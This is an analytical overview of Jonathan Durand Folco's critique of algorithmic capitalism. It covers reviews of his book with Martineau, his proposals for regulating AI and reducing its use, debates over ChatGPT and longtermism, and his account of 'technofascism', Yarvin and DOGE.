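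Ouellet complains that they have no critical theory of technology. They write that the problem is the capitalist social relation around AI, not AI in itself. Ouellet takes this to mean that AI is more or less neutral, whereas he thinks the needs of capital are part of its design. AI grew out of cybernetics, a science of control and communication that dates from the Second World War and treats people and machines alike as processors of information. The American military and its suppliers funded it. Ouellet is also annoyed that they dismiss a whole tradition of philosophers, including Lewis Mumford, as technological determinists. Mumford's view was nearly the reverse of determinism, since he thought the first great machine was the social hierarchy that built the pyramids with very simple tools.

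Ouellet has a good point about Mumford. His charge of neutrality is less fair, because the sentence he quotes goes on to say that capitalism determines much of AI's path. Their real disagreement is over how much AI would be worth keeping under different owners. Durand Folco told Berthier that even a post-capitalist world would need AI in some settings, though he wants much less of it. Ouellet doubts that further technical development can free anyone. But a technology's origins don't settle this, since the internet also began as a military project and volunteers used it to write an encyclopedia.

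Ouellet's criticism of the book's claim to novelty is more serious. He argues that large corporations have long profited from controlling markets, and that marketers were already developing ways to track consumers after the war. In 1904 the economist Thorstein Veblen described how firms make money from patents, brands and other intangible assets. Such assets now account for 95% of the value of the five largest listed companies, and Ouellet regards data as another intangible asset. He therefore denies that algorithms have replaced finance as the organising principle of capitalism. He argues that shareholders' demands and deregulation helped create the platforms, and that the technology giants still behave like other financialised corporations. He also accuses Durand Folco and Martineau of falling for a story about an AI revolution that investors tell to justify their investments.

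Ouellet also rejects the idea that people who post on social media produce value. In Marx's theory, as he reads it, the value of a product depends on the labour time needed to reproduce it, and copying data takes almost none. If a shoe company advertises on Facebook, Durand Folco and Martineau would say that Facebook's users helped create the value Facebook receives. Ouellet would say that the workers in the shoe factory created it, and that Facebook takes a share because it controls access to customers. Users have a case for wages if they are workers; otherwise, it makes more sense to challenge the monopoly. Ouellet agrees with Durand Folco and Martineau that none of this is feudalism, though his emphasis on rent brings him closer to Cédric Durand than they are.

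Part of the dispute matters only to people who accept Marx's theory of value, but the historical objection does not depend on it. Durand Folco and Martineau can reply that they never denied continuity, since they say that algorithmic capitalism builds on neoliberal capitalism before superseding it. There is no agreed test of how much has to change before one stage becomes another, so the dispute is partly about words. But whether finance still sets the terms on which technology firms operate is a question of fact, and Ouellet cites several studies to support his answer.

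Ouellet's remaining objections are philosophical. He says Durand Folco and Martineau reduce neoliberalism to policies such as privatisation and free trade. He sees it above all as a social philosophy, which Friedrich Hayek founded on the idea that markets process information no planner could gather. Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early neural network in the 1950s, drew on Hayek's work. Ouellet concludes algorithms that use people's data to steer them fulfil neoliberalism instead of replacing it. Durand Folco, by contrast, told Berthier that algorithmic capitalism absorbs neoliberal thinking but sometimes conflicts with it. His view has some merit, because Hayek believed that no central body could know enough to direct an economy, and a company with data on billions of people seems to be trying to gain that kind of knowledge.

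Ouellet is especially scathing about the book's virtue ethics. He follows the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought that talk of ethics conceals a deeper crisis, in which societies lose the shared meanings that let them create their own institutions. Ouellet says Durand Folco and Martineau should have looked for a basis for such institutions in the norms of actual societies, which is an odd criticism given that Durand Folco also wrote a treatise on communes.

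### Other reviews and the English edition

Reviews titled *Jonathan Durand Folco et Jonathan Martineau, Le capital algorithmique* appeared in journals on industrial relations (Vultur, 2023), labour history (Cossette, 2024) and socialism (Leduc, 2024).

Mircea Vultur, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, found the book clear, instructive and well documented, but also militant and in places speculative. The pages on American imperialism, a theme Durand Folco had taken up in 2020, exasperated him. He would rather trust the small, spontaneous adjustments of a market economy, a position close to Hayek's. Vultur would like Durand Folco and Martineau to draw more on Hayek, whose influence Ouellet accuses them of overlooking.

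Samuel Cossette, of UQAM, liked the book better. He praised its "very robust" critique of technofeudalism and thought it was already a reference work, especially in French. He also found it overlong and scattered. He thought some chapters spent many pages defending points that specialists already accept, and that the framework Durand Folco and Martineau built from Fraser, Zuboff and Crawford soon gave way to a more conventional Marxism. He also thought their discussion of emotional labour focused too much on domestic AI, when researchers in media studies and education have studied it more widely. He called the virtue ethics clumsy and attributed this to their lack of expertise in ethics. This explanation is strange, because Durand Folco, the first author, has a doctorate in philosophy and had been writing about virtues since 2020.

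Saint Paul University contributed $2,000 to a translation in 2023, and Durand Folco's CV at the university lists the English edition of his book with Martineau, from the left-wing publisher Verso, for 2026. The edition's publicity quotes Cossette's praise for "a well-founded and researched argument". In the same sentence of the review, Cossette adds that readers may sometimes have to search for the thread.

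## What does he want done about AI, and why does he write of technofascism?

Durand Folco and Martineau have written much more about what is wrong with algorithmic capitalism than about what to do instead. In *The AI Fix* (Martineau and Durand Folco, 2023), they look closely at smart fridges and robots for the elderly, and end by hoping that further research will lead to "practical strategic responses". But in a 2023 article in *Le Devoir*, they called for regulating AI and for leaving algorithmic capitalism. A government could start regulating AI right away, whereas leaving algorithmic capitalism requires a different economy.

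### What a government could do now

His most definite proposal is to draw "red lines" around decisions that people must keep making themselves. He told Berthier about software that American courts tried out for parole decisions. It used a prisoner's past behaviour and social profile to estimate whether release was too risky, and it reduced Black prisoners' access to parole because it had learned from records of earlier injustice. Durand Folco would let machines make decisions that hardly affect anyone's life, or whose criteria people can easily explain. He would have humans make those with a large effect "and/or" an opaque process.

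The "and/or" leaves much unclear. A points system for social housing is easy to explain but has a large effect on people's lives, so it seems to fall on both sides of the line. He also complains that officials often rubber-stamp the machine's output, so a law that only required a human signature would change very little.

Bias is a weaker reason for red lines than he suggests, since the biased records came from human decisions. A better reason is that a prisoner can demand an explanation from a judge and appeal. In *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a special issue of Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme to which Durand Folco also contributed, Dominique Peschard lists demands of this kind, including the right to refuse automated treatment and to know the reasons for a decision.

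Durand Folco also wants people to use less of the technology, a principle he and Martineau call *technosobriété*. It means keeping devices and software that still work, giving up digital tools where they are not essential, and building less infrastructure. Public bodies could start by applying it to their own purchases.

He wants public, cooperative or municipal ownership of the infrastructure that remains. He wrote an article on local technological sovereignty in 2025 and returned to the subject in *L'Aiguillon* (2026), the bulletin of Attac Québec, an association that campaigns against the power of finance. In the bulletin, he recommends free software and asks organisations to host their own data. He rejects building Google data centres that run on Quebec's hydroelectricity, an idea he attributes to the province's premier, François Legault. He says this is a practical necessity as well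 as an ethical matter, because Quebecers now depend on American firms that support Donald Trump. A city could run servers, much as it runs waterworks, but new public servers add to the ecological footprint unless they replace private ones, so sovereignty and sobriety can conflict.

He and Martineau expect little from voluntary ethics. In another *Le Devoir* article from 2023, they dismissed Montreal's "responsible AI" as moral varnish. This follows from their theory, since a statement of principles doesn't change what a company needs from its algorithms.

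### What would mean leaving capitalism

Durand Folco's best example of the limits of regulation comes from Canada, where Ottawa passed a law to make platforms share revenue with the news media. Meta responded by blocking news on its platforms, and people had to paste in text and share screenshots instead. He concluded that Canadians were at the mercy of a few companies, even when their government tried to regulate those companies. A supporter of regulation could reply that Canada is a fairly small market and that several countries acting together would be harder to defy.

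The other reason is that regulation does not change the technology's purpose. Martineau and Durand Folco describe the technology boom of the 2010s as a "technological fix" for an economy in crisis, which offered gig work to the unemployed and health apps in place of accessible health care. Samsung's smart fridge lets its owner check for milk by phone, but programming it is a new chore, and it collects data on how the household eats. They also cite James Wright's study of care robots in Japan, in which staff had to maintain the robots and elderly patients refused to do what a robot asked unless a human was present.

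They concede that a fall-detecting device could be very useful, but they object to a world in which it must also collect data and maximise profit. They therefore find Shoshana Zuboff's demands, such as a "right to sanctuary", too close to an ordinary liberal defence of privacy. A privacy law could stop the device from sending data to an insurer, but it would not help a badly paid carer.

Durand Folco (2024) calls his alternative a "communisme décroissant et technosobre", a degrowth communism that uses technology sparingly, in the subtitle of *Dépasser le capitalisme algorithmique par les communs*. Given his attachment to commons and communes, he presumably doesn't mean a Soviet-style state. In the interview with Berthier, he said that public debate should determine which uses of AI serve the common good.

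Commons seem unlikely to produce the most capable AI. A neighbourhood can run a server, and a group of cities could adapt a model released by someone else, but training a leading model costs far more than they could raise. Durand Folco could answer that a sober society would do without one. That answer is consistent, but such a society would still have to deal with firms and states that did not share its restraint. His federation of communes would face the same problem.

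### Whether to unplug the machines

Eric Martin and Sébastien Mussi, who teach philosophy in Quebec colleges, would go further. In the magazine *Relations*, they debated with Durand Folco and Martineau whether people were indignant about ChatGPT for the right reasons (Martin et al., 2024, *ChatGPT*). Each pair wrote its own statement without replying to the other, so readers have to work out where they disagree.

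Martin and Mussi accept that plagiarism, bias and unequal access are real problems, but they see a much worse one. They borrow an idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that the "system", roughly the economy and the bureaucracy, was colonising everyday life. They also take up the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag's view that people become fully human only by entering a language, a culture and a society, and they see this as the main task of education. A pupil who asks a machine to think and judge for her misses this, however good the essay is. They would stop the computerisation of schools until someone proves beyond all doubt that it has major educational benefits. After that, they would unplug the "capitalist machines" and work out a democratic technology and economy.

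Durand Folco and Martineau hardly mention pupils. They call ChatGPT a symptom of algorithmic capital and concentrate on workers, inequality, surveillance and the environment. Employers raise their expectations of output once staff have the tool, and workers who can pay for the best version get ahead of those who cannot. Image generators learn from artists' work and then compete with the artists. To make ChatGPT less offensive, its maker, OpenAI, used a contractor that paid Kenyans under two dollars an hour to label violent texts, and several of them developed post-traumatic stress. Durand Folco and Martineau also cite an estimate that adding ChatGPT to a search engine would multiply the emissions of each query by five. (That figure dates from February 2023, and companies have since made models far cheaper to run.)

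If a public cooperative built a chatbot, paid everyone properly and ran it on clean power, most of what Durand Folco and Martineau object to would disappear. Martin and Mussi would still object, because pupils would still not be doing their own thinking. But keeping chatbots out of schools would do nothing for the Kenyan workers. Unlike Durand Folco and Martineau, Martin and Mussi say what schools should do now, but their standard of proof amounts to a ban, because education research almost never puts anything beyond all doubt.

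### Loss of control and the far future

Martin and Mussi end with a slogan in English, "shut it all down", from a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, whoever owns it. They use the slogan for a different purpose.

Durand Folco does not seem to have written about loss of control in Yudkowsky's sense, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against them. He comes closest when he tells Berthier that people end up trailing behind automated decisions that nobody can fully explain, but a ministry that relies on such software could still switch it off. The editors of the Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme issue, not Durand Folco himself, call the fear of a superintelligent computer taking over society unfounded for the time being, while demanding immediate and much stricter regulation. They wrote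 this in early 2024, when AI systems could do far less on their own. Durand Folco's red lines would also help somewhat against loss of control, since they limit how much people hand over to machines.

Many people who worry about loss of control are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Durand Folco criticises longtermism in a 2026 book chapter with Martineau and Myriam Lavoie-Moore, who has studied the use of AI in Quebec's health system. The chapter is about the tension between technological utopia and catastrophe in three currents of thought they label longtermist, eugenicist and "evasionist".

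In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, Durand Folco (2026) criticises a discourse, influential among technology insiders, that combines promises of paradise with warnings of disaster. Its proponents want to merge humans with machines, colonise galaxies and build a civilisation on an all-powerful AI, and they justify these goals by a utilitarian calculation over thousands or even millions of years. By such a calculation, if ten quadrillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of losing them by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today. Someone who reasoned like this could put off helping a Congolese miner indefinitely.

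He calls the whole discourse "TESCREAL", an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for seven movements. They include transhumanism (which aims to enhance human beings through technology), effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism. In a 2024 reply in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context.

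Brennan has a point, at least about AI. Many longtermists want companies to slow down because they think advanced AI could end the future they care about. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Durand Folco counts among the heirs of the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin, put both "existential risk" and "de-growth" on a list of enemies in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Durand Folco does acknowledge some difference, saying that a more radical and antidemocratic ideology soon overtook the longtermist one.

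### Quiet fascism

On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump's second inauguration, *Le Devoir* published an article by Durand Folco that welcomed readers to the era of "techno-fascism". He uses the word, as other authors do, for the alliance between technology magnates and an authoritarian nationalist government. His book *Fascisme tranquille* followed in October. According to the publisher's description, he treats fascism as a continuum with several stages and thinks defending the liberal order will not be enough to stop it.

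The stages come from the American historian Robert Paxton. A fascist movement emerges among activists and intellectuals, takes root in national politics, comes to power, exercises it, and either radicalises or decays into ordinary authoritarian rule. In Attac Québec's bulletin, Durand Folco places the United States between the third and fourth stages and Russia and Hungary at the fourth. He puts Israel at the fifth because of what he calls the genocide of the Palestinian people. He says Quebec and Canada have moved from the first stage to the second since the early 2000s.

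Durand Folco sometimes uses "quiet fascism" for a cultural atmosphere that prepares the way for a fascist regime, and sometimes for a position between conservative nationalism and the open far right. He applies the second meaning to Legault's government, which had introduced bills that would make it harder for unions and community groups to challenge laws in court. He insists he is not calling Legault a fascist.

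He knows the objection that people use "fascism" to discredit anyone they oppose. He answers that a doctor doesn't wait for the final stage of a cancer before treating it. But most of the movements Paxton studied never came to power, so reaching the second stage doesn't reliably predict what will happen next. Paxton declined to call Trump a fascist until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The word is easier to defend for the United States than for Quebec, where "authoritarian nationalism" would describe the same bills without predicting where they lead.

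### How Silicon Valley changed sides

The 2026 article, in the journal *Possibles*, condenses two chapters of the book. Durand Folco describes it as interpretive and critical work based on documents and the analysis of ideas and concepts, without field research. It therefore includes no interviews with technology executives or officials that might show which ideas motivated them.

In his account, algorithmic capitalism at first coexisted easily with liberal democracy, while its leaders promised to make the world a better place. He dates the first break to 2016–2021, when Trump won an election, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook data for political campaigns, and the press turned against the big technology companies. Trust in democratic institutions was already falling, and the pandemic weakened it further. The pandemic also brought together people who had had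 little in common, such as alternative-health activists, neo-Nazis and small-business owners angry about public health rules. The radical right used social media skilfully to win them over. In 2024 and 2025, much of the technology elite also moved to the far right.

Durand Folco thinks such a coalition needs a shared vision, but he finds two different ones. Trump and his populist supporters are paleoconservatives, who favour tariffs, traditional values and staying out of foreign wars. The technology elite prefers neoreactionary accelerationism. Accelerationists want to speed up capitalism instead of resisting it, an idea that began on the left with the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The British philosopher Nick Land later turned it into an argument for rule by a technological elite.

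The two ideologies do not fit together easily, since followers of one look back to a national past and followers of the other hope to escape nations altogether. Interests may explain the alliance better. Durand Folco himself mentions deregulation and the $500 billion Stargate project for AI infrastructure, and he concludes that the magnates rallied to Trump cynically. If he is right, some of them will presumably leave when the alliance no longer serves their interests.

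### Yarvin's plan and the use of AI

Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug. He believes that democracy has failed and that a competent king should run the state the way a chief executive runs a company. He calls the universities and media that spread egalitarian ideas "the Cathedral". According to Durand Folco, the investor Peter Thiel funded Yarvin, and Vice-President J. D. Vance has acknowledged Yarvin's influence.

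One of Yarvin's proposals is a "patchwork" of small city-states, each run as a business. Residents would have no vote, but they could move to another city-state if dissatisfied. Durand Folco sees a first example in Starbase, a Texas town of about 300 people, most of them employees of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They voted to incorporate the town in May 2025. The example must be uncomfortable for Durand Folco, a municipalist who also wants towns to have more power. But he wants residents to govern their town together rather than be its customers, as they would be under Yarvin's proposal.

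Yarvin set out his other proposal, the "butterfly revolution", in 2022. An elected president would take complete control of the government and restart it. Trump would act as chairman of the board and choose an experienced executive to run the country. The plan has seven steps: campaign on autocracy, purge the bureaucracy, ignore the courts, co-opt Congress, centralise the police, close the universities and established media, and bring supporters into the streets.

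Durand Folco sees the purge in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk ran from January to May 2025. Yarvin had been calling since 2012 for the government to "retire all government employees". DOGE set out to cut hundreds of billions of dollars. Its staff used AI to look for savings and launched a chatbot for the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. Durand Folco borrows Eryk Salvaggio's description of this as an AI coup. Salvaggio argues that the administration presented AI as a cure for waste but was trying to automate democratic decisions. The danger is that whoever controls the software faces less resistance, because software generally carries out orders that officials might object to.

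That fear is reasonable, but a chatbot for office staff is weak evidence of a coup. It would matter more to know whether AI decided who lost a job or a benefit. Under his red lines, only people would make such decisions.

The other matches vary in quality. Pressure on Harvard, Columbia and public broadcasters resembles an attack on the Cathedral. For the courts, Durand Folco cites the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, but that ruling protects a president from prosecution and does not allow him to ignore judges. For the supporters in the streets, he cites $170 billion for immigration enforcement and detention, but armed federal agents are not a crowd of supporters and would fit better under the police. American conservatives wanted to shrink the civil service long before Yarvin started blogging, so even a close match doesn't prove that anyone followed his plan.

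Durand Folco wrote about resistance again in *Le technofascisme est parmi nous* (2026), an article for the magazine *À bâbord !* with a subtitle about how to confront technofascism. His fullest answer is in Attac Québec's bulletin. He believes that fascism thrives among isolated people who feel powerless, so he starts with neighbours sharing tools and eggs, holding street parties and looking after their back lanes. He also calls for broad coalitions around the cost of living and housing. Although he hopes to end Quebec's dependence on Silicon Valley, he wants the left to produce more podcasts and viral videos for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. He admits that the algorithms often favour the right, but thinks that if the left leaves the platforms now, it will no longer reach most people.
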